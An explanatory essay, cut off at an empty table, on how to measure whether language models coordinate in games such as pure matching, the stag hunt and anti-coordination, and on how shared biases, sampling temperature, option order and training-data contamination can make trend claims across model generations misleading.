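# Measurement problems in tracking language-model coordination over time

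## What is being measured when language models are said to coordinate?

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, as do "agents", which carry out tasks over many steps. Developers often run several agents as a team, commonly as copies of one model, and the agents sometimes have to fit their actions together without communicating. Since about 2023, researchers have studied how well models do this by having them play small games from economics. Some also compare older models with newer ones and report a trend, but the meaning of that trend depends on what the games measure.

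### Games in which choices must fit together

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, represents a simple game as a payoff matrix. This is a table that gives each player's reward for every combination of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry uses the rules of the road as its standard example of a coordination game. For two drivers, Ann and Ben, the matrix might look like this, with Ann's reward first in each pair:

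| | Ben keeps left | Ben keeps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, which means neither driver could do better by switching alone. Both keeping right is another, equally good equilibrium, so a driver who understands the matrix perfectly still doesn't know which side to take.

In the encyclopedia, the term "coordination game" covers only games in which players gain by doing the same thing. For language models, it is more useful to include any game in which players do well only if their choices fit together, either by matching or by differing in the right way. Tests of models mostly use four kinds of coordination game.

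- Pure matching, as on the road. Success requires only that both players land on the same option, and it doesn't matter which.
- The stag hunt. In the story that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry tells, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can settle for a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each, a hare 3, and a stag hunt without the partner 0. Then the stag is the better bet only if the partner will hunt it with a probability above three quarters. Success requires enough confidence in the partner to take the risky option.
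- The battle of the sexes, which some authors call Bach or Stravinsky. Both players want to match but they prefer different options: one gets 10 and the other 7 if they meet at the football, the reverse at the ballet, and nothing if they go separately. Success requires that one of them give way, or that they take turns if they play repeatedly.
- Anti-coordination. Two agents choose which of two files to repair, and if both pick the same file the other stays broken. Success requires different choices, so each player needs some way to know which part is theirs.

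### Coordination and cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma, the most famous game, is not on that list. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on a version in which two players who cooperate get 8 points each and two who defect get 5 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore scores more by defecting whether the partner cooperates (10 rather than 8) or defects (5 rather than 0). A player who wants only points has no need to guess what the partner will choose, whereas in a coordination game the best choice depends on what the partner chooses.

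Cooperation is accepting a personal loss or risk for a joint gain. A model can cooperate every time without any information about its partner, and can still defect when it predicts its partner perfectly. The stag hunt is a borderline case between cooperation and coordination, because hunting the stag is risky but no player gains by betraying a partner who hunts it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes the game's difficulty as coordination risk.

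The literature does not distinguish cooperation from coordination very well. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) groups the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes under "social dilemmas", but reports opposite results for them. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, define cooperation as a willingness to bear personal costs for a group, but their "cooperative profile" includes a game that they call a coordination game. In that game, each player earns twice the lowest effort anyone makes, minus their own effort. Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Coordination*, use "pure coordination" for longer teamwork games in which agents "must cooperate to maximize gains".

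The distinction between coordination and cooperation matters because models score differently on the two. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games and scored each separately. Coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, while cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but treating cooperation rates as a measure of coordination would make models that coordinate about equally well look very different.

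A model can also score well without coordinating. In experiments by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 earned 87% of the points available to it in games of the prisoner's dilemma family, partly because it never cooperated again after a single defection by its partner. In the battle of the sexes, GPT-4 chose its own favourite option every time, while its scripted partner alternated between the two options, as people often do. Their choices therefore matched in only half the rounds. When asked to predict the partner's next move, GPT-4 got the alternation right from the fifth round on. It still did not act on these predictions, so the low match rate reflects something other than a failure to understand the partner.

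### Focal points

People solve pure matching problems much better than the payoff matrix alone would suggest. In the 1950s and 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling explained this with focal points, options that stand out enough that players who cannot communicate expect each other to choose them. He asked people to name a letter or a number, trying to match a partner's answer. The most common replies were "a" and "1", according to researchers at UC San Diego. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with numbers from 1 to 100. Two players who choose at random match one time in a hundred, yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

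Schelling's best-known question was where to meet a stranger in New York if the two of you had not agreed on a place. Many of the people he asked were students at Yale, and a large share answered the information desk at Grand Central Station. In an interview with Steelman (2005), published as *Thomas Schelling*, he explained that most students in New England then attended men's or women's colleges, couples met in New York, and all the trains went to Grand Central. When he put the question to students decades later, they almost never gave that answer. The players' shared background had changed, though the game had not. A test that counted only "Grand Central" as correct would have recorded a collapse in students' ability to coordinate.

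### From a prompt to a score

To test a model, researchers first turn the matrix into a prompt, the text that the model receives. In each of ten rounds, Akata and colleagues stated the rules in plain words, named the options J and F to avoid suggestive labels, listed the results of earlier rounds and asked for a choice. Software called a test harness sent the prompts, read the answers and turned them into moves and scores.

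A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the software that runs it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the likeliest token is nearly always chosen, and higher settings make less likely tokens more common. Akata and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and accepted a single token as the move. They scored each player by its points as a share of the most it could have earned.

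Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, did nearly all of this differently. Their games last one round, so the models have no history to learn from. Each model sees the payoff table and returns a probability for every action, mostly at a temperature of 0.7. The harness rotates the action labels between trials because some models favour whichever action comes first. Akata and colleagues dropped several smaller models that chose the first option more than 95% of the time. The score compares the joint payoff *a* with the best joint payoff *O*, the worst joint payoff *W*, and *N*, the payoff of the worst equilibrium in which both players behave alike.

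- If *a* is at least *N*, the score is (*a* − *N*) / (*O* − *N*).
- If *a* is below *N*, the score is (*a* − *N*) / (*N* − *W*).

In the road game, *O* is 2 and *W* is 0. The equilibrium in which both drivers toss a coin gives *N* = 1. A pair of models that match 80% of the time earns 1.6 on average and scores 0.6.

### Copies, and partners that are not copies

In self-play, copies of one model play each other, while in cross-play, different models do. The terms come from research on agents that learn by practice. Hu, Lerer and colleagues pointed out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) that agents trained against themselves develop private conventions that fail with new partners. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn in self-play to avoid each other. They settle on swerving left or right more or less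 at random, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time.

Two copies of a language model have usually had no joint practice at a game, but they share something stronger. They have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, while each holds its own conversation and sees nothing of the other's. Given the same prompt, they draw their answers from the same probabilities. This makes matching easy and differing hard, and Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, work out by how much. If *N* copies choose independently among *K* options with the same probabilities, the chance that all of them agree can be as high as 1. The chance that all of them differ can be no higher than

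(1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

If two identical copies of a model must choose different options from a set of two, their best chance of success is one half. If four copies must divide four jobs, one each, it is about 9%. Greater intelligence doesn't improve these odds as long as nothing tells the copies apart.

Giving two copies of a model different names may not be enough to make them act differently. Yuan and colleagues had two copies collect eight balls, where a ball counted only if exactly one copy reached for it. At temperature 0 the pair never finished, because both copies went for the same ball, collided, revised their plans in the same way and collided again. Calling one of them Leader and the other Follower did not help. A higher temperature led them to make different choices on some steps, but it also made them worse at a companion task in which both had to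 choose the same ball.

Sinishaw and colleagues found the same pattern in weaker models. Several small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored above zero at matching and below −0.5 at anti-coordination. GPT-5.6 Luna, however, scored at least 0.86 at anti-coordination. In the simplest version of that game, copies with identical prompts cannot average above zero on this scale, so something in the prompts must have distinguished the two copies, probably their player numbers. If so, the score partly measures whether a model detects and uses such a cue.

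Results from self-play may not hold when different models play each other. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments of *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models that cooperated every time with their own copies fell into mutual defection when paired with a small one. This finding concerns cooperation, but I know of no reason to expect coordination to be different.

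### What a trend claim asserts

Researchers who compare language models over time have to specify which models they are comparing. A product name such as "GPT-4" may refer to different versions in different months. A snapshot is one exact, dated version. A generation is a set of models that a developer releases as successors to an earlier set. It usually includes both large and small models, so comparing last year's large model with this year's small one mixes the effects of age and size.

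A trend claim says that later models coordinate better or worse than earlier ones. For it to hold, the scores being compared must reflect the same ability, and a change in that ability must account for the difference between them. In the battle of the sexes, GPT-4 matched a partner scripted to alternate in 50% of rounds. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in a game of the same name. These figures support no conclusion about whether OpenAI's models made progress, because the first is a share of rounds against a script, while the second is a position between an equilibrium and an optimum in a single round against a copy of the model.

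People want such trends mainly to forecast how teams of copies will perform. Games are quick to run, and some evidence suggests they predict real work. Kumar and colleagues put 41 open-weight models through six games, then had the same models work in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that made more effort in the lowest-effort game wrote more accurate reports, and the games typically ran 67 times faster than the team task. These models were all available at one time, so a forecast must also assume that the relation holds from one generation to the next. The choice of game matters too. In the tests of Sinishaw and colleagues, Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in the two-player battle of the sexes but was among the two best models in games between teams.

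A trend claim holds only if the games, payoffs, wording, labels and order of the options stay the same between rounds of testing. The partner must be of the same kind, whether a copy, another model or a script, and the model must be told the same things about it. The temperature, amount of reasoning allowed before answering, number of rounds played, harness and scoring rule must also stay the same. The models must be identifiable snapshots of comparable size, which is harder to arrange once a provider has withdrawn the older ones. Newer models must not have gained an advantage from exposure to text about the test. In every round of testing, a high score must come from coordination rather than a habit of giving the same answer whether or not there is a partner to match.

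## Does a high matching score show coordination or only a shared bias?

Two copies of a language model will often name the same city even when neither is told about the other. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to name a city, a colour, a month and nine other such things. Two independent answers from the same model agreed 58% of the time on average. When the prompt promised a reward for giving the same answer as another model, agreement rose to 72%. Most of that agreement was therefore present without any request to coordinate, so a trend in the higher figure alone could largely reflect how repetitive the models are.

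### The coordination index

Economists measure matching with the coordination index, which Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, used with human players. Suppose *n* players answer a question and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*. The index is the sum, over all options, of

*m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

There are *n*(*n* − 1) ways to draw one player and then another, and in *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) of them both players chose answer *j*. The index is therefore the match rate, the share of pairs whose answers are the same. If 35 of 50 players call heads and 15 call tails, the match rate is (35 × 34 + 15 × 14) / (50 × 49), or about 0.57.

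A normalised version multiplies the index by the number of options, *K*. Random choice then gives 1 whatever the length of the list, and unanimity gives *K*. Short and long lists therefore have the same minimum score but different maximums, since perfect matching gives 2 on a two-option list and 5 on a five-option list.

With a language model, researchers replace the *n* players with *n* independent queries. Let *p*ⱼ be the probability that a copy answers *j*. Neither copy sees the other's answer, so both answer *j* with probability *p*ⱼ², and the index estimates

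*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ².

The "− 1" in the formula prevents an answer from being paired with itself, which would inflate the result in small samples. For two different models with probabilities *p* and *q*, the match rate is the sum of *p*ⱼ*q*ⱼ instead.

This calculation uses only the answer probabilities, so a researcher can work out how often copies will match by querying one copy at a time. The formula also implies that the average of two models' match rates with their own copies is never lower than their match rate with each other in cross-play. The difference is half the sum of (*p*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ)². When no partner was mentioned, Ballestero and colleagues found 36% agreement across pairs of models, against 58% between copies. A gap in that direction follows from the arithmetic, so it is not evidence that models recognise their own copies.

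### Temperature and the order of the options

If a model answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 at temperature 1, two copies match with probability 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%. Changing the temperature to *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one.

| Temperature | Probability of A | Probability of B | Copies match | Copies differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
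| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 52% | 48% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 58% | 42% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 65% | 35% |
| near 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 0% |

Every row uses the same model, with no reasoning about a partner. A tester who changed the temperature from 1 to 0 between rounds would see the matching score rise from 58% to 100%.

The calculation is exact only when the answer is a single token. A model that reasons first generates many tokens before it answers, and temperature affects all of them. Temperature still seems to change agreement in the same direction, though. When Ballestero and colleagues reran their questions at different temperatures, higher ones lowered agreement whether or not the prompt rewarded it. Testers also can't always control the temperature. GPT-5.6 Luna ran at its own fixed default in the tests by Sinishaw and colleagues.

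The order of the options can matter as much. If a model always takes the first of four options, two copies of it that see the list in the same order will match every time. If the harness shuffles each copy's list independently, the same option comes first in both lists 25% of the time, so the copies match as often as if they had chosen at random.

Recent models do behave like this. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six of them on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. In one version, the payoffs gave the model no reason to prefer either action. Gemma 4 31B, when it reasoned before answering and played the side that wants to match, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in at least 348 of 360. Foster varied the order in which the actions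 were listed, so each action received about half of the choices. Copies of a model given the same prompt would have matched more than nine times out of ten, but someone who saw only the totals would infer that the models chose at random and that copies would match half the time.

List order mattered much less for most of these models when the payoffs favoured one action. In pure matching games, the payoffs don't favour any one action, so a habit of choosing by list position can affect the outcome most.

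If both players see the same list, "take the first" is a good focal rule, and Aharon and colleagues report that some models' explanations justify the choice this way. The answer alone doesn't show whether it came from habit or from a guess about the partner. Shuffling each player's list separately keeps either one from reliably producing a match. Open questions such as "name a city" avoid the list, but they don't remove the model's other biases.

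### Asking the same question without a partner

Experimenters who work with people met this problem long ago. People also have favourite answers, and two people with the same favourite will match by accident. Mehta and colleagues therefore compared players who were rewarded for matching with others who simply had to pick an answer. In a later study by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues (2010), which Aharon and colleagues use as their human baseline, participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham worked under three instructions:

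- "Pick": choose any option.
- "Guess": predict what a randomly assigned partner will choose.
- "Coordinate": choose the same option as a partner who is trying to do the same.

When players simply pick an option, their choices show what comes to mind unprompted. When they guess another person's pick, they also use a belief about that person. When they try to coordinate, they can also look for a rule that both would think of, even if it leads to an option that neither would pick for its own sake.

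Players in Nottingham had normalised scores of 1.20 when picking, 1.98 when guessing and 2.18 when coordinating. On a five-option list, those scores correspond to match rates of 24%, 40% and 44%. In Amsterdam the scores were 1.12, 1.27 and 1.85. Most of the rise in Nottingham came with guessing, which is consistent with players predicting their partner's favourite and choosing it. Guessing raised the score only a little in Amsterdam, so players there probably coordinated in some other way. Aharon and colleagues found that, when asked to coordinate, the Amsterdam players shifted towards options that lacked a feature all the others shared. Players in the two cities answered different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

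People who merely pick match little more often than chance, so a high score under "coordinate" is informative even without the picking control. Models match much more often when picking, so their scores need that control. For example, an older model might match its copies 58% of the time when picking and 74% when coordinating, while its successor goes from 90% to 92%. The successor scores 18 points higher on coordination, but the instruction to coordinate added 16 points for the older model and only 2 for the successor, so ranking them by gain would reverse the order.

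Ballestero and colleagues found several reversals of this kind in data that they collected in November 2025. They had a third condition too, "diverge", in which the prompt rewarded an answer different from the partner's. These are the rates at which copies agreed for four of the 16 models, with the averages for all models and for 301 people:

| | Pick | Coordinate | Diverge | Gain from pick to coordinate |
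| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.12 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.26 | −0.10 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.21 | +0.37 |
| Average of 16 models | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.27 | +0.14 |
| People | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.04 | +0.17 |

Gemma 3 27B has the highest coordination score of all 16 models, but its three rates show no evidence that the reward made any difference. DeepSeek-70B doubled its match rate but still scored well below Gemma.

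The gain is not a clean measure of skill either. A model that already matches 90% of the time when picking can add at most 10 points. Dividing the gain by the largest possible gain partly corrects for this. In the imagined pair, the older model achieves 38% of its possible gain and the newer one 20%. When the baseline is close to 100%, however, a few answers can change that ratio a lot. The "diverge" condition is more useful there, because a high matching rate can fall a long way. Claude Sonnet 4 matched less often when told to match than when picking, but its rate fell to 0.26 when it was told to differ, so it was clearly responding to the reward. It had no better answer to converge on than the one it already gave by default.

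Even three match rates can miss a change in behaviour, because they ignore which answer the copies agreed on. Suppose a model says "7" in 95% of its replies when picking a number and "1" in 95% when coordinating. The gain is zero, although the model has switched from its favourite to a number that a partner is more likely to think of. Comparing answers across conditions, as well as within them, reveals the switch. Across all the models that Ballestero and colleagues tested, the number 1 made up 5.8% of answers under "pick" and 78.8% under "coordinate". The letter "e" was the fifth most common pick but made up half of the answers under "coordinate". These shifts are the study's best evidence that models do more than repeat their favourites when asked to match.

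The control has to differ from the test only in the reward. In the main experiment, the "coordinate" and "diverge" prompts also told the model to think thoroughly, but the "pick" prompt did not. Ballestero and colleagues therefore reran "pick" with the extra instruction, and their results held.

### Matching and differing in the same test

A test can also expose a shared bias by including games in which that bias is harmful. Sinishaw and colleagues did this on the largest scale, with about 53,000 one-shot games. They tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, which run on their providers' servers, and 11 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each player was told that the others were running the same model and that it should maximise its own reward. The players could not communicate.

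The matching score runs from −1 to 1, and in the simplest matching game, players choosing at random would score zero on average. A score above zero shows that the players' choices fit together better than chance, but not why. With two equally good options, the score is twice the match rate minus one. A model that answers A with probability 0.7, regardless of its partner, would score 0.16 when paired with a copy of itself, and one that always answers A would score 1.

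Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. The open-weight models were far less consistent. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in the stag hunt and in public goods, where players give up something of their own for a shared benefit, but most scores elsewhere were lower. Larger open-weight models did not consistently score higher than smaller ones, and offering ten actions instead of two made little difference.

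Larger groups did much worse. In games between two teams of two or three players each, the best open-weight models scored only 0.13 for coordination when players had two actions to choose from. With three actions, nearly all team scores fell below zero. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two hosted models out of the team games because of the cost, so whether their near-perfect two-player results would carry over is unknown.

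The most informative result is that Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B scored above zero at matching but below −0.5 at anti-coordination. Lack of skill can't by itself explain this, because players who chose at random would score about zero in both games. In the simplest anti-coordination game, with two actions and equal rewards, a score of −0.5 means that the copies chose the same action 75% of the time. With ten actions, it means they did so 55% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. To do this much worse than chance, both copies must favour the same action, and that shared bias would also give them a good score at matching.

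A score of zero at anti-coordination, by contrast, is not a sign of bias, because it means the model did as well as it would have by tossing a coin. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes two identical robots as unable ever to separate when they choose between two charging bays that each hold one robot. That is true if the robots follow a fixed rule, but if each tossed a coin, they would separate half the time.

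The negative scores could also arise because copies reason about each other in the same way. A copy might expect its partner to take A and so choose B, while the partner reasons identically and also chooses B. A "pick" condition could distinguish this from a fixed habit. Copies with a fixed habit would give their usual answer, whereas copies trying to outguess each other would both move away from it. Sinishaw and colleagues did not include such a condition, and their three control games, among them matching pennies and a version of rock-paper-scissors, all involve an opponent.

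They also told the players in every game that the others were copies, so it is unclear whether this information helped. Ballestero and colleagues told some models that they faced an identical copy and others that they faced another person. This considerably changed the models' written reasoning about their partner but barely changed the results.

Success at both matching and differing is much harder to attribute to a fixed bias, which would help in one game and hurt in the other. Such a bias can favor differing as well as matching. Yuan and colleagues tested a salience-based rule that kept agents apart even in tasks that required them to meet. The two hosted models that Sinishaw and colleagues tested did well at both matching and differing, so they probably adapted to the game.

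### Rotated labels and stated probabilities

Two details of the method affect how far these scores can be trusted. The paper by Sinishaw and colleagues doesn't specify whether both players in a trial saw the action labels in the same rotation. For a model that always takes the first option in a matching game with two equally good actions, the possibilities lead to very different scores:

- If both players see the same rotation, they match every time and score 1. Rotation changes only the action on which they match.
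- If the harness rotates each player's list independently, they match half the time and score 0.
- If the second player's list is always one place ahead of the first player's, they never match and score −1. The same habit would look like perfect anti-coordination.

The paper's check for label bias is the spread of a game's score across rotations. Under a shared rotation, this check would miss the bias because the model would score 1 in every rotation, making the spread zero.

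If the options were rotated independently for each player, a pure habit of choosing the first one would score about zero in the anti-coordination game too. The scores there were negative, so either the players shared a rotation or the models favoured particular actions for another reason, such as a slightly higher payoff. The harness could record the order each player saw to show whether they shared a rotation.

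The harness scored the probabilities that each model stated, not an actual move. This removes the luck of a single draw, but the score describes only a stated strategy, which the model may not follow when it has to act.

Foster tested that step by giving models the probabilities and asking them to choose accordingly. When the two probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the likelier action, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies. When asked to choose between two letters with equal probability, GPT-6 Luna chose the letter listed first in the instruction 84% of the time. Copies given the same prompt would then match at least 73% of the time, compared with 50% if they followed the instruction.

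If models treat their own stated probabilities in the same way, their coordination scores could change greatly. Two copies that each state 0.7 and 0.3 would average −0.16 in the two-action anti-coordination game if they sampled from those probabilities. If both instead took their likelier action, they would collide every time and score −1. In the matching game, the same change would raise their score from 0.16 to 1. Foster prescribed the probabilities and used different models from Sinishaw and colleagues, so the size of the gap in Sinishaw and colleagues' games is a guess.

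A test should score stated probabilities if software will draw the move. When Foster let models request random numbers, their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. For agents that choose directly, the test should score the choice. Sinishaw and colleagues also asked each model for an intended action, so they could calculate both scores from the replies they already have and compare them.

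### When a shared bias is good enough

When two agents must save their work under the same folder name, their user may not care why the names match. If the agents choose the same name 92% of the time, the arrangement works that often. People also rely on shared favourites, and a match that comes from a shared favourite is just as useful as any other.

The raw match rate is also the right figure for some harms, because they are equally large whether the systems tried to match or merely shared a bias. In a worked example by Ballestero and colleagues, two firms use AI to screen job applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each firm's system can concentrate on CVs or on cover letters, which are equally informative. If the two systems concentrate on different documents, 73% of each firm's hires are highly productive. If both concentrate on the same one, only 69% are, because the systems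 make the same mistakes about the same people.

For claims like these, an uncorrected match rate is enough if the test resembles the intended use. The copies need to have the same snapshot, temperature, prompt and order of options. Real agents often have different instructions and conversation histories. When Ballestero and colleagues gave the models different personas, agreement fell.

To show that newer models have become better at working out what a partner will do, researchers need to include the "pick" condition in every round of testing, record which answers changed, and preferably add a game in which the players must give different answers. Without these, the match rate could rise just because newer models' answers vary less.

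A rise in matching that came only from a shared bias would be bad for a team of copies that has to divide up its work. Ballestero and colleagues found that the pairs of models that agreed most when simply picking an answer also tended to agree most when rewarded for giving different answers.

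## Have the models already read about the games they are tested on?

Copies of a model share more than favourite answers. They have also read the same books and papers, many of which discuss coordination games. The Yale students whom Schelling asked about New York could not have read his book, because he had yet to write it, but a current model has almost certainly seen it discussed. Researchers speak of contamination when a model's training data contain a test, its answers or research about it. In a mathematics exam, contamination simply makes the score too high. In a coordination game, the effect depends on which of these things the model has absorbed:

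- The text of a standard game, with its name, payoffs and textbook solution. This helps where textbooks recommend an action, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, but no textbook can say which side of the road a partner will choose. It hurts if a tester changes the payoffs and the model plays the familiar version anyway.
- The ability to recognise a game's structure under new labels. A model that sees two agents and two broken files as an anti-coordination game can look for a cue that tells the agents apart. This raises its score, but it would help just as much with real files, so it is a skill rather than a distortion.
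- Published findings on how people or models play. A model that has read that most people say "1" when they try to match on a number can say "1" without thinking about its partner. Its score rises on the questions that researchers have written about.
- The test's own items, with the answers that earlier models gave. Pure matching has no answer key, but a published table of the commonest answers can serve as one.

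Suppose a test has 20 questions, and copies of an older model give the same answer to each one 60% of the time. A paper then publishes the most common answers to ten of them. If copies of the next model match 90% of the time on those ten and still 60% on the rest, the overall score rises from 60% to 75%, even though the new model is no better on questions whose answers weren't published.

### The dispute over the naming game

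In the naming game, members of a group meet in random pairs and each proposes a name. A pair succeeds if the names match. Over many meetings, the whole group may settle on a single name without anyone organising it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 copies of a model. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in May 2025 and started the main argument about contamination in this field.

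Each copy chose from ten letters, which the harness listed in a new random order every time. Copies gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt described a game with one partner and showed the copy its last five interactions. The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. Groups of copies of each model settled on one letter, and for three of the models this happened by about the 15th round. Some letters won more often than others, even in models whose individual copies had no initial preference. The researchers also scripted some players to always choose a different letter, and a large enough minority of these players could overturn an established convention.

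Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, proposed a more mundane explanation. They argued that a model that recognises the game may only be reproducing what it has read, and that its behaviour in the game would look the same if it were not. They showed the same game description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any theory in social science, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice, though fewer predicted the final convergence.

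Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation code used a rule from the classic naming game, in which players who match delete every other name from their inventories. If so, the rule would make later matches on the same name more likely whatever the model did.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argued that the models did not recognise that they were in a group. When asked five times each whether they faced one player or a population, eight models always answered one player. A model that identifies only one other player can hardly be steering a population towards an outcome in its training data. Flint Ashery and colleagues also argued that the letters are equivalent, so there is no correct one to recall, and that models following a script would not abandon an established name under pressure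 from a minority. They defended the deletion rule as a standard part of the naming game.

The objection about deletion looks weak, because in one experiment, groups of Llama 3.1 copies that had already agreed on one name drifted to the other without any scripted players. They could not have done so if a match had left each copy with only one name to choose.

The argument about the single partner makes a deliberate plan for the whole group unlikely, but a model could still have learnt from its training data how to treat one partner. With two names to choose from, Q and M, Llama 3.1 repeated its choice 99.4% of the time after a match and took its partner's name 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. It may have learnt from its training data that this is sensible or worked it out from the payoffs, and its choices don't show which.

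However, that rule alone cannot create a convention. When a Q player meets an M player, each takes the other's name, so the pair still contains one of each. If everyone followed the rule exactly, the number of Q players would never change. Consensus has to come from departures from the rule, and Llama 3.1 was more likely to depart from it in favor of M. After two mismatches in a row, the model chose M in 85% of the cases where the rule called for M, but Q in only 45% of the cases where it called for Q. It is hard to think of a published text that would have taught the model this bias.

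Individual responses of this kind can produce group outcomes even if no player knows how the group is expected to behave. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how likely a copy of Mistral 7B was to share a post when a given number of its contacts had shared it. From these measurements they predicted quite accurately how far posts would spread through networks of 1,000 copies, none of which had any memory or could see the whole network. The method doesn't show where the individual responses came from.

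The experiments with committed minorities are less conclusive than the reply suggests, because a model that had only learnt to copy its partner after a mismatch would also adopt the minority's convention. The size of the minority needed to overturn a convention is better evidence. In laboratory experiments with people, about 25% of the group is enough, but among the models the figure ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar experiment with other open-weight models and could estimate the tipping point for seven of them. None fell within the human range of 21% to 25%. Models reproducing the published result should have come closer to it.

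A model may also recognise a game without acting on what it knows about it. Bin Tareaf asked 12 models, outside the game, to name the experiment from its instructions. Their success did not predict how they played, though with so few models only a strong relation would have been visible. In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024), Huang, Li and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 play a well-known game in which the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average guess. The standard solution is zero, but the copies guessed about 50 in the first round. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in very different styles, although all had presumably been trained on the same literature.

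Barrie and Törnberg therefore showed that the models could have recalled a sensible way to treat a partner, but not that recall explains what the groups did. The lopsided choices and scattered tipping points are evidence against that explanation.

### Knowledge that a test cannot remove

Removing the relevant text from the training data would be the ideal remedy for contamination in most tests, but in coordination tests it would destroy the ability being measured, because focal points depend on shared knowledge.

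Shared knowledge helps players coordinate about as well whether it comes from New York or from Schelling. Two economists who have never visited the city can still meet at the information desk because both have read about it, and so can two models. Published findings about models can also become shared knowledge. When Flint Ashery and colleagues offered the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A because individual copies strongly preferred it. Now that this result is in print, a later model has an additional reason to choose A, because its partner was probably trained on the same paper. Publishing which option models choose therefore creates a correct answer among options that were otherwise equivalent.

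A rise in the score caused by such reading is real in the limited sense that the newer models match more often on those questions. But it is not good evidence that they would match more often on tasks whose usual answers haven't been published, such as when two agents must independently choose the same folder name for a client's files.

Later models can also be trained on more material about these games. Flint Ashery and colleagues put their code in a public repository, Barrie and Törnberg did the same with their models' answers, and Bin Tareaf released 8,220 transcripts of games. This lets other researchers check the work, but it also makes the test items and past answers available for training. An old model and a new one can therefore take the same test after different amounts of exposure to this material, and that difference will tend to grow as more studies are published.

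A developer could also train on a test deliberately. *Gaperon* (2025) analyses this as a game between developers, in which each gains by contaminating its model more than the average but loses general ability and risks detection. Under some conditions, all developers contaminate to the same degree in equilibrium. Rankings would then be unaffected, but scores would still rise over time. Developers are unlikely to target small academic tests of coordination, at least while these tests carry no commercial prestige.

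### Standard games against altered ones

An experimenter can look for recall by changing a familiar game and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* did this with the prisoner's dilemma. It first removed the game's name and described a neutral task, then rescaled the payoffs without changing which action was better, and finally renamed the actions Circle and Square. It also generated new dilemmas with random payoffs. The table gives the share of rounds in which the first player cooperated with a copy of itself.

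| Version of the game | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
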